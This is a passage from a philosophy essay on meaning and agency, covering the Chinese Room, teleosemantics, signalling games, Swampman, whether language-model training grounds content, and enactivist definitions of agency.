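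Searle later restated the argument in a form that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". The axioms are that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, that minds have contents, or semantics, and that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. Searle concludes that programs alone are not enough for minds. The room is meant to make the third axiom convincing.

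Searle distinguishes the intentionality of a person who understands English from what he later called "as-if" intentionality. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle takes these as metaphors, which come naturally because our tools serve our purposes, so as-if intentionality isn't a weaker kind of intentionality. A map's derived intentionality is different because the map does mean something to its users. On Searle's view, the thermostat understands nothing, and the words a computer prints have meaning only for the people who program it or read the output.

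Searle accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he says an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. His target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role and not its material. Searle holds that brains produce intentionality through their particular physical and chemical properties, much as plants carry out photosynthesis. Whether other materials have the same causal powers is an empirical question. A program by itself has none of these powers, because the same program can run on silicon, water pipes or a person with a rule book.

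Searle argues that simulating understanding does not produce it, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add. The comparison with rain therefore works only if understanding is more like rain than like addition. Searle would say that even the adding depends on users who read the symbols as numbers. He does not identify which properties of brains produce understanding, so his positive claim about brains is much less developed than his argument against programs.

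### The system, the robot and the person inside

According to the systems reply, the person in the room understands no Chinese but is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole does understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

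Some defenders say the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that they are nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. Searle adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

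Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to think the system understands. But his answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing he contains can. This needs an argument, because a system can have properties that the one running it lacks. For example, when a modern computer imitates an older one, a program on the imitated machine can crash while the modern computer runs normally. When Searle describes what the Chinese subsystem knows, he is describing what *he* knows about it. Turing saw that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is, and in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett thinks this helps explain how beings that do understand reasons could arise.

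In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so its symbols have causal connections with the world. Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes his point that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. As with the systems reply, the person inside may be the wrong place to look for understanding. Davidson would ask how the robot's words connect with the things around it and how that connection arose, and the ignorance of one component wouldn't answer that question.

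Searle gives a similar answer to a proposal to simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the pipes reproduce only the pattern of the nerve cells' firings and not their power to produce mental states. Someone who thinks the pattern itself produces mental states will not accept this argument.

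### Half a billion years of arithmetic

The room is easy to picture because we imagine a person looking things up at a normal speed. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, work out how long a person would take to do the calculations of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. They assume roughly one arithmetical operation per weight for each token. Reading an essay of 1,750 tokens and writing a summary of 250 tokens then takes

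2,000 × 175 billion = 350 trillion operations.

If each operation is like multiplying two five-digit numbers and takes ten seconds, the job takes 3.5 × 10^15 seconds. Working 40 hours a week, Searle would need about 470 million years to finish the summary, or a few million lifetimes. Barandiaran and Almendros round this to 500 million years. They warn that an intuition that works at one scale may fail at another, and cite an estimate that a human brain does an equivalent amount of processing in about a second.

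This weakens the intuition considerably. When we imagine Searle in the room, we picture someone who could notice whether he was beginning to understand. Nobody could survey 350 trillion multiplications in that way, and the person's failure to find meaning in any one of them is no more informative than the fact that a single neuron doesn't understand English. Searle's answer to the systems reply is weakened most, because we would now have to imagine someone who has memorised 175 billion numbers and be confident about what his mind would contain.

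However, the scale of the calculation doesn't show that it produces understanding. Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for semantics applies to any amount of syntax, and he can fairly ask why more of it should help. His opponents need to explain how the model's states come to be about anything, but Searle also needs an argument for his claim if he can't rely on the intuition.

### Meaning that comes from consciousness

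Searle came to connect understanding with consciousness. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* develop this connection into a general theory that all original aboutness comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an influential defence of this theory in 2002. When someone sees a red apple on a table, the experience seems to present an apple without anyone having to interpret it. The theory could also settle what a thought is about when behaviour does not, as with the dog and the oak. If there is something it is like to think of a tree as an oak, that may differ from what it is like to think of it as the oldest tree in sight.

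Most beliefs are not conscious most of the time, which makes it difficult to tie aboutness to consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle answers that an unconscious state is about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. This accounts for the sleeper's belief, but psychologists also attribute content to early stages of vision that could never become conscious. Searle has to treat that content as merely as-if, although it helps explain what people see.

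Under this theory, if we don't know whether a system is conscious, we don't know whether it has original meaning either. If a language-model agent has no experiences, its reports about the faulty software have only the meaning that people give them, however well it repairs the code. If it does have experiences, it could have original meaning, but only if they are of the right kind, since a creature might feel warmth without understanding any English. The agent's ability to converse well would not settle whether it has original meaning unless it was also evidence of consciousness. The same applies to a bacterium or a plant, though neither produces words that could mislead us.

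The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who reject the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness.

### Whether consciousness requires life

The most prominent recent defence of a biological requirement is *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025). The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues there that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are. His view therefore leaves open whether a bacterium is conscious. The argument is mainly about consciousness, and Seth treats intelligence separately. He defines it by what a system can do, and allows that a system could in principle be intelligent without any experience. To conclude that a computer cannot mean anything, one would also have to accept the theory of phenomenal intentionality.

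Like Searle, Seth disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough. Computation in Turing's sense applies rules to symbols, and only the order of the steps matters. A brain also has continuous electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between cells, and events whose exact timing may matter. A digital computer can approximate these, but Seth points out that this is not the same as having them. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, a summary of Seth's later views, uses metabolism as an example. Some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate it too.

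Seth also proposes a reason why people expect machines to become conscious. We regard language and reasoning as distinctively human and know that we are conscious, so we tend to assume that a machine that talks is conscious too. This is a good reason to distrust a first impression of a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot isn't conscious.

The main objection is that the relevant properties may not be unique to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, makes this point about most of the properties that Seth explores. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and argues that it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth himself concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. If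 electromagnetic fields or precise timing turned out to matter, engineers might build a nonliving device that had them. Metabolism would more directly support the claim that consciousness requires life, but no one has yet shown that metabolism contributes to experience.

### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett rejects the assumption, shared by Searle and the defenders of phenomenal intentionality, that people have a kind of aboutness that does not derive from anything else. He returns to the vending machine moved from the United States to Panama. If the owner of a Panamanian soft-drink franchise chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts there counts as a correct detection. If the machine reaches Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning when someone puts the machine to use. No further fact inside the machine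 determines what its accepting state means.

Searle would agree about the vending machine, but Dennett says the same about people. He imagines that a man called Jones is moved, without his knowledge, to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, believers in original intentionality hold that there must be a fact about whether he wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact beyond what the best interpretation of Jones supports.

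Dennett argues for this with a story about a robot. Somebody who wants to live until 2401 builds a robot to carry the capsule they will hibernate in. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots. It develops goals that its builder never thought of, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its passenger. He argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because it was built to serve someone else, ours do too, since natural selection shaped our bodies as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes.

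This is a strong reply to anyone who denies original meaning to a thing merely because it has a designer. It is less effective against Searle, who allows that an artefact could think if it had the causal powers of a brain. He would object that a program runs the robot.

As Dennett acknowledges, the comparison with genes also has a weak point, because a map gets its meaning from people who have thoughts about the town, whereas genes and natural selection have no thoughts. He replies that selection can still favour a heart for pumping blood rather than for the sound it makes, and that this gives the heart a purpose that nobody had in mind. If a history of selection without a mind can also make an inner state correct or mistaken, aboutness need not start with a mind. Searle would answer that such a history produces only more as-if intentionality.

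## Meaning from information, selection and learning

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others have tried to explain aboutness using only ingredients that can exist without minds. One is information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. The other is a history in which evolution or learning kept a type of state because of what earlier states of that type did. They want to explain original intentionality, so neither ingredient can depend on what anybody believes or intends.

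### How a signal can be wrong

Dretske started with a relation he called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. In one of his examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door because nothing else in the neighbourhood makes doorbells ring. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, a ring would no longer indicate that a person is at the door.

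Indication leaves no room for error. If a doorbell's ring indicates a visitor, there is a visitor, so a ring caused by a squirrel doesn't indicate one. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, also rules out error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If the person's "cat" state represents whatever causes it, it represents cats or crumpled paper, and so it is correct about the paper. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content.

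Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping and not for the thumping noise they also made. Similarly, a state may now cause an animal to snap or flee because earlier states of that type indicated food or danger. If the state occurs when there is no food or danger, it fails to perform its function and is in that sense mistaken. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic*. A thermostat's sensor also has a function, but that function comes from people.

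### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Dretske looked for a natural mistake in some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them.

The bacteria seem to have misrepresented where the safe sediment is. But Dretske saw that one could also describe the magnets' function as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated the sediment, but they did that by indicating the field. Being able to find the sediment by its dim light as well would not settle which description is right, because the function of their internal state might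 then be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

In 1986 Dretske concluded that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with definite content. His reason was that for these creatures, there is no fixed list of cues that a state could represent instead of the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the cues any creature actually uses form a finite list. The learning requirement also seemed to rule out mistakes by innate perceptual systems, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content at all.

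Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the bacterium, the consumer is the mechanism that moves it in the direction set by its own magnets. This movement helped earlier bacteria only when it took them towards less oxygen, whether or not that was also north. Millikan therefore takes the content to be the direction of less oxygen, so the bar magnet causes a real error. By this test, a bacterium can represent something, and be wrong about it, without learning or thinking.

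Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general rule for what a state represents. If a consumer whose function is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C under which B leads to E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call they look up, which helps if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

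A signal can even be false most of the time. Suppose a monkey loses one unit of fitness by looking up when there is no eagle and a thousand by missing an eagle. Calling is then beneficial whenever the chance of an eagle is above about one in a thousand. A theory based on correlation would have difficulty here, because the call might occur with clouds far more often than with eagles.

Papineau's account also avoids a regress. If a state had meaning only because somebody had a thought about what it meant, that thought would need another thought to give it meaning, and so on. For Papineau, the monkey needs no such thought, because it interprets the call by doing what is appropriate when an eagle is near, so the interpretant, in Peirce's terms, can be an action.

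### Fly, food or small dark thing

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet that an experimenter throws past it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its visual signal means:

| If the signal means | Thrown pellet | Small edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| "frog food" | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
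| "small, dark, moving thing" | Correct | Correct | Mistake |

Only a frog with brain damage is likely to snap at the hand, but the last column shows that some error is possible under every reading.

Fodor argued that evolution cannot determine whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If all such things in the frog's habitat were flies, aiming at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always both pumped and thumped, but only pumping helped them spread. This reply deals with mere side effects, but the frog is a harder case because both properties played a causal role. The fly's look triggered the snap, and its nutrients fed the frog.

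Millikan says the frog's signal means "frog food", since snapping helped earlier frogs only when they caught food. Karen Neander says it means "small, dark, moving thing". She looks at the system that produces the signal, and argues that selection can favour a response only to something the system can respond to, and a frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrients. Nicholas Agar combines the two as "small, dark, moving food". Dennett thinks the lack of a single answer is harmless, and Papineau accepts it for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Millikan disagrees with Dennett about how far this indeterminacy extends, arguing in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that uncertainty about what selection favoured is local and that most of nature's purposes are fairly definite.

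Critics say that Millikan's method gives contents that are too specific. Catching a fly helped a frog only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby, yet the frog's signal hardly means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, in which a mutation arises that lets them see red. They enjoy the colour, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's account, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She points out that we also want to say that a tortoise recognises food, although it cannot see that something is nutritious.

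*How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes to settle such disputes by asking which contents fit with science rather than which seem intuitive. Vision science favours Neander's reading, because it holds that the brain represents visible features before anything hidden behind them. Millikan's reading is better for predicting when a snap will feed the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no existing solution is convincing. Each reading may serve a different explanation, but then the content of the frog's representation depends partly on what we want to explain, which brings teleosemantics closer to Dennett's view than Millikan would like.

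### Signals that arise without a mind

Biologists and philosophers also study meaning with a simple mathematical model that David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and can only send a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and both parties get a reward when the receiver chooses act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2. They do best if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each with the right act. Either pairing of signals with states works equally well, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by changing it alone.

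Lewis assumed that both parties reason about each other, so his model presupposes thoughts, as Godfrey-Smith (2012) points out in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. Skyrms replaced the reasoning with natural selection or simple learning.

A simple model with urns and balls shows how the learning can work. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs that act. Both put their balls back, and if they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

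Suppose they first succeed with state 1, signal A and act 1. The chance of signal A in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance of act 1 after signal A. In state 2, the chance of succeeding through signal A is now 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the chance of succeeding through signal B is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the next success there is more likely to link state 2 with signal B. These small advantages tend to build up until each signal goes with its own state and act, even though nothing in the process understands a signal.

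Signalling does not always emerge. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) reports that when one state is much more common than the other, simulated populations often come to ignore signals and always perform the act that suits the common state.

Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a signal raises the probability of state 1 to 0.9 and lowers that of state 2 to 0.1. Then:

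- for state 1, log2(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits
- for state 2, log2(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.3 bits

These two numbers together are the signal's informational content. Weighting them by the new probabilities gives the total amount of information, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits. A signal that made state 1 certain would carry one bit.

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how probable a state is, rather than how much its probability has changed. For example, a signal that raises the probability of a flood from 0.001 to 0.01 produces a change of 3.3 bits, but a flood is still unlikely. He suggests treating the new probabilities as the signal's content, here 0.01 for a flood and 0.99 for no flood. Neither definition of content depends on whether the signal is useful. Shea and colleagues note that the signal's informational content would be the same if the receiver always responded with the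 worst possible act.

The measure also doesn't account well for falsehood. One time in ten when the signal is sent, the actual state is state 2. Skyrms says that the signal then carries misinformation, because it has raised the probability of a state other than the actual one. But the signal gives state 2 a probability of 0.1, which is exactly how often state 2 occurs when the signal is sent. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, also finds that Skyrms's account has trouble with misrepresentation. He proposes that a signal's content is the information it *would* carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states get different signals.

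Shea and colleagues add a second kind of content, which depends on the states that explain why the sender and receiver keep behaving as they do. In their courtship example, a female gets a payoff of 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality male and 1 from refusing. Males get 2 from mating and 1 otherwise, but displaying reduces the payoff by 1/4 for a high-quality male and 1/2 for a low-quality male. In one stable arrangement, high-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that display.

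In that arrangement, half of the displays come from low-quality males, so the probabilities alone fit "high quality" no better than "low quality". But both sides gain from the signal only when the male is of high quality, and those matings keep the practice going. Shea and colleagues therefore say that the display has the *functional content* "high quality". A low-quality male that displays sends a false signal, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her. Functional content gives Millikan's idea a mathematical form. By this standard, the signal in the earlier example is false one time in ten, provided that the receiver's response pays off only in state 1.

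### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical creatures can differ in what they think. Davidson accepted this about Swampman, an imagined accidental duplicate of himself, because it had no past dealings with the world. On teleosemantic theories, Swampman's parts also lack functions, because selection did not shape them. Its heart is not *for* pumping, and its brain states are not for indicating anything.

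Papineau (2022) defends this view in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* but states the objection to it forcefully. It seems odd to deny that a duplicate of Papineau can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in and the attractions of the dry bank, even if it cannot think about his wife, whom it has never met.

Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Tercel, except that the needle on what looks like its fuel gauge does not move with the fuel. The gauge has not failed, because nobody designed it to do anything, though we might call it broken. Perhaps we credit Swampman with thoughts only because everything else that looks so well designed has a history of design or selection.

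This account is more convincing about functions than about minds. Many philosophers think a creature's present physical state alone determines whether it is conscious. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and then it presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, which is already a kind of aboutness. Dretske can answer that Swampman isn't conscious either, but anyone who finds it hard to deny that Swampman has thoughts will find it even harder to deny that he is conscious.

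Millikan, Neander and Papineau reply that they are trying to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, rather than analysing the everyday idea of it. A liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water, and Swampman might likewise only appear to represent things. Peter Schulte objects that being H2O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas a history of selection cannot explain what a brain state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without one. Papineau answers that history is what unites representations as a natural kind, though he concedes that it may add little to our understanding of how they work today.

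That concession makes rival theories that don't rely on history more attractive. In "success semantics", for example, a belief's truth condition is the set of circumstances in which the actions it prompts satisfy the believer's desires, and this theory could apply to Swampman. The best argument for history is that it explains malfunction. A dialysis patient's failed kidneys no longer clean the blood, but they are still kidneys, and their history explains what they are supposed to do.

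Papineau also says his reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. If the world contained many such creatures, science could not have found that everything that represents has a history of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the question for real systems, since language models perform complex cognitive tasks without having evolved. It recommends Nicholas Shea's theory, on which functions need not depend only on biological evolution. An important difference between a language model and Swampman is that the model owes its organisation to training.

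### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Teleosemantic theories need more than evolution to explain what thoughts mean. Our ancestors' survival did not depend on thoughts about quarks or democracy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such sophisticated concepts the most serious problem for these theories. Dretske therefore appealed to conditioning and Papineau to learning. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it keeps some variants and not others, even if it never copies them. Millikan adds that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that make them. An octopus may produce an entirely new skin pattern, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus against the seabed it is on.

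Reinforcement learning resembles selection quite closely, since it makes high-scoring outputs more probable, much as success adds balls to an urn. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights as it learns to predict text, is less similar. It calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty for prediction errors and makes it, so no rival versions compete. Still, the resulting structure exists because structure of that kind lowered the penalty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues on similar grounds that the weights, like evolved structures, encode the functions for which training selected the model.

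Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models meet both conditions that theories of content require, because their internal states carry information about the world and training can give those states the function of carrying it. They apply this argument mainly to models trained with human feedback. They do not claim that such models understand anything, so they leave the Chinese Room aside.

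Even if training gives a model functions, these may have nothing to do with the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that training on text prediction rewards probable words. True sentences are often probable, but training also rewards the model for repeating a myth that is common in its training text. Truth would then be a by-product, as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also raises doubts about whether predicting missing words can supply functions directed at particular things.

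This objection is too strong if it covers every state in the model. In a written record of a chess game, the next move depends on where the pieces are. A state that tracks the pieces can therefore improve prediction *because* it tracks them, just as the frog gets food by responding to small, dark things. Training can favour a state for tracking something when the tracking is what improves prediction. Experiments on the model are needed to determine whether a particular state does this.

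Human feedback changes what training rewards. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* accepts that training with this feedback tends to select against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the model's connection with the world is only derived from the people who rate its answers. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to find food and escape danger, whereas training selects models for adequate language.

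Human involvement alone can't make the content borrowed. A theory of how aboutness *first* arose must begin with selection that involves no intentions, but once there are minds, they can do some of the selecting. People bred sheepdogs to respond to sheep, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is not borrowed from the breeder. Cojocariu's objection is stronger when it concerns what the raters reward. A breeder sees whether the sheep go into the pen, but a rater often just compares an answer with what they already believe, so training rewards any mistake the raters share. As with the bacterium's magnets, it is unclear whether the state's function is to track the facts or something more immediate that usually accompanies them, in this case the raters' opinion.

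The software-repair agent has a stronger claim to original content if its training rewarded repairs only when the program passed its tests. Training would then have preserved internal states because they helped the agent find real faults, without anyone judging each attempt. That claim would be stronger for content about code than for content about dogs or fire, although training might still have selected for passing the tests rather than for producing working programs.

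Applying Millikan's account to such a system also requires deciding which part of it is the consumer. One could say that the later layers of the network use the states of the earlier ones, or that the harness uses the model's output, and the content may depend on the choice. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that teleosemantics explains what determines content in a system that already uses contents, but takes that kind of organisation for granted when explaining how representation began.

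## Agency as self-maintenance

Teleosemantic theories explain what a heart is for by what earlier hearts did. Another tradition explains it by what the heart does now, which is to keep alive the body that supplies it. On this view, a living thing has goals because it must constantly rebuild itself, and it acts when it deals with its surroundings in ways that help it do so. It can be an agent without a mind, an evolutionary past or an observer who finds it useful to credit it with beliefs.

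### From Kant's organism to adaptivity

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that an organism is "cause and effect of itself". A tree grows leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, but he did not claim to know that they do.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher writing in the 1960s, concluded that an organism's existence is a goal for it, because that existence depends on what it does. A stone lasts by staying as it is, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter and dies if it stops. It doesn't need any particular atoms, as long as it keeps finding new ones.

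In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this organisation in general terms and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes speed up the reactions, and the membrane holds everything together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components. Varela later used the broader term *autonomy* for networks that sustain themselves in a similar way but need not consist of chemical reactions.

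*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) argues that autopoiesis is not enough for agency. For example, a cell might be able to produce itself at any temperature between 10°C and 40°C but be unable to respond to temperature. As the water around it warms from 25°C to 39°C, the cell remains just as autopoietic, but it dies soon afterwards when the water passes 40°C. Because autopoiesis is all or nothing, it gives no basis for saying that 39°C was already worse for the cell than 25°C.

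Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and counteract it. A cell that leaves 35°C water for cooler water is treating the heat as bad while it can still escape. Adaptivity comes in degrees, since some organisms can cope with more kinds of threat than others. It also gives things in the environment a value for the organism, a process enactivists call sense-making. Sucrose is food for a bacterium that can digest it, though nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food.

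### Who draws the observer's boundary?

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the fullest enactive definition of an agent in *Defining Agency* (2009). They object that most definitions rely on terms such as "action" and "goal", which are no clearer than "agent". They start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment, and derive three conditions from it. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry) and regulate those interactions by its own norms (normativity).

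Most definitions of agency take individuality for granted. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Gravity holds the planets together, but Barandiaran and colleagues think an observer still has to decide what belongs to the planetary system. A robot's parts form a single moving body, but its designer decides what counts as the robot working properly.

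Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define itself as an individual. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, which is also a system, would need a second observer, and so on without end. They follow Jonas, who held that artefacts get their identity from people while organisms have their own. This contrast resembles the one between derived and original intentionality.

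The regress shows that some boundaries can't depend on an observer, but it leaves open whether some agents' boundaries do. Once some creatures have set themselves apart, they could draw a line around a robot and ask whether it acts. Excluding the robot requires the further claim that only a system that makes itself a unit can have goals of its own, which the regress doesn't support.

The argument does count against the view that all boundaries are arbitrary. We may choose whether to count Abel and colleagues' stick as part of the person using it, but not whether a cell builds a membrane. Maturana thought that distinguishing a system from its background always requires an observer, but the cell would still have to produce the membrane that the observer picks out.

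### The diver and the gliding bird

An agent must also do something, not just undergo things, but it need not supply most of the energy for its movement. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and it is surely acting when it steers with slight movements of its wings. The source of energy therefore can't be a general test for action, even though it distinguishes a bacterium that propels itself from one that drifts in a current.

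Barandiaran and colleagues object to the alternative of testing for statistical influence, which means checking whether changes in the system reliably come before changes in its surroundings. In their example, two people go over a cliff, one diving into the sea and the other falling. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a split second at the start, so statistics could hardly separate the dive from the fall without a large sample of nearly identical cases.

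Their own proposal is that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. They write this as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the equations for dS/dt and dE/dt, the rate at which each changes depends on the current state of both, so neither has a special role in these two equations. Q represents all the conditions that shape the interaction, such as whether there is ground underfoot, and p represents those the agent can alter. In the equation for Δp, the agent's own state changes some of these conditions during a limited period T.

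Before the dive, solid ground holds the diver up. The diver's muscle movements, which are changes in S, take the diver over the edge and so change p. From then on, S and E interact under the conditions of free fall. The effect of the movements depends on the rest of Q, since the same movements a few metres back from the edge would have produced only a hop. The diver cannot alter gravity, which belongs to Q but not to p. By tilting its wings slightly, the bird changes how the wind acts on it, and the wind supplies most of the energy for its movement.

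This handles both examples, but it makes the difference between agent and environment depend partly on the model. A modeller could treat the angle of the wings as another variable in S, and the special equation for p would disappear. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot be rewritten this way. But they admit that the choice is often the modeller's and that they would like a more principled account.

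A thermostat arguably meets the condition too. When it switches the boiler on, it changes how the heating system and the room affect each other. If it isn't an agent, that must be because it lacks individuality or norms.

### Tremors, kittens and bacteria

A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't something the person does. Barandiaran and colleagues say the tremor lacks a norm, a standard by which the movement could succeed or fail. The law of gravity isn't a norm in this sense because a planet cannot fail to obey it, whereas a bacterium can fail to reach food. The standard must also be the system's own. A thermostat that lets the room get cold fails only by its owner's standard, because nothing in the thermostat depends on the room being warm.

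They apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces its own membrane | No: the flow is ordinary physics | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: the movement comes from the body | No | No |
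| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother brings it about | Yes: the kitten needs the warmth | No |
| Bacterium swimming as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes: swimming helps to maintain it | Yes |

The osmosis, the tremor and the warming of the kitten each lack exactly one condition, which is why Barandiaran and colleagues consider every condition necessary. No case lacks only individuality, because they think activity and norms make little sense without an individual to have them. The bacterium in the table swims in a way that depends on its metabolism, but only experiments can show how far this is true of real bacteria.

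Enactivists argue that because a cell falls apart unless its reactions run in certain ways, some conditions are good for it and others bad, whatever anybody else wants. This is their explanation of where norms come from. One may doubt the step from "must, in order to survive" to "ought". A candle flame must keep melting wax in order to burn, yet hardly anyone would say that it ought to, so enactivists need to explain how a cell differs from a flame.

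### The organisation behind the conditions

The three conditions let us recognise an agent, but Barandiaran and colleagues also want to specify what kind of system would meet them. Their definition requires the following:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and would tend to run down outside the network.
2. The environment consists of the outside processes that affect the network and are open to its effects.
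3. The network needs certain conditions in order to continue, and these depend on the environment.
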